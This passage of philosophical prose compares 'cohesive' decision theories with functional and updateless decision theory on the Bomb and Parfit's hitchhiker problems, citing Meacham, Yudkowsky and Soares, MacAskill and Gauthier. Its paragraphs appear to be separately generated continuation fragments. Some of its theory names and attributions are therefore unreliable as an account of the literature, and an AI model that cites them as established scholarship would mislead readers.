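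Evidential cohesive theory also gives this advice in more cases than functional theory does. If the predictor had relied on nationality instead of a simulation, a functional theorist could call the connection a mere correlation and take the right box. Evidential cohesive theory could still require the left box if the correlation was strong enough. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that functional theory is too vague to give real recommendations and that the recommendations it supposedly gives are implausible. Evidential cohesive theory is precise enough to avoid the first objection, but that precision also prevents its supporters from avoiding the left box by revising an unfinished account of logical dependence.

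Someone who wants to pay the driver but avoid the bomb could look for a theory between these and the standard ones. *Two Types of Updatelessness* holds that a theory can secure the benefits that earlier planning brings the agent in her actual situation without making sacrifices for other possible selves. Gauthier's test separates the two cases similarly. Even after paying, the hitchhiker is better off than she would have been without her assurance, while an agent who burns to death is far worse off than if she had never had a plan.

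Bomb is a bigger problem for evidential cohesive theory than for updateless theory, judged by the standards of each theory's supporters. Meacham says we are justified in accepting his theory to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct, and few people will find it intuitive to choose a visible bomb over a $100 fee. Yudkowsky and Soares prioritize the utility an agent can expect, so they can accept taking the left box because the policy that requires it almost always saves her the fee. MacAskill denies that their theory does well even by that standard, since an agent facing the bomb gets far less utility by following it. His objection is weakest against causal cohesive theory, which lets her take the right box whenever the prediction came too early for her plan to affect it.
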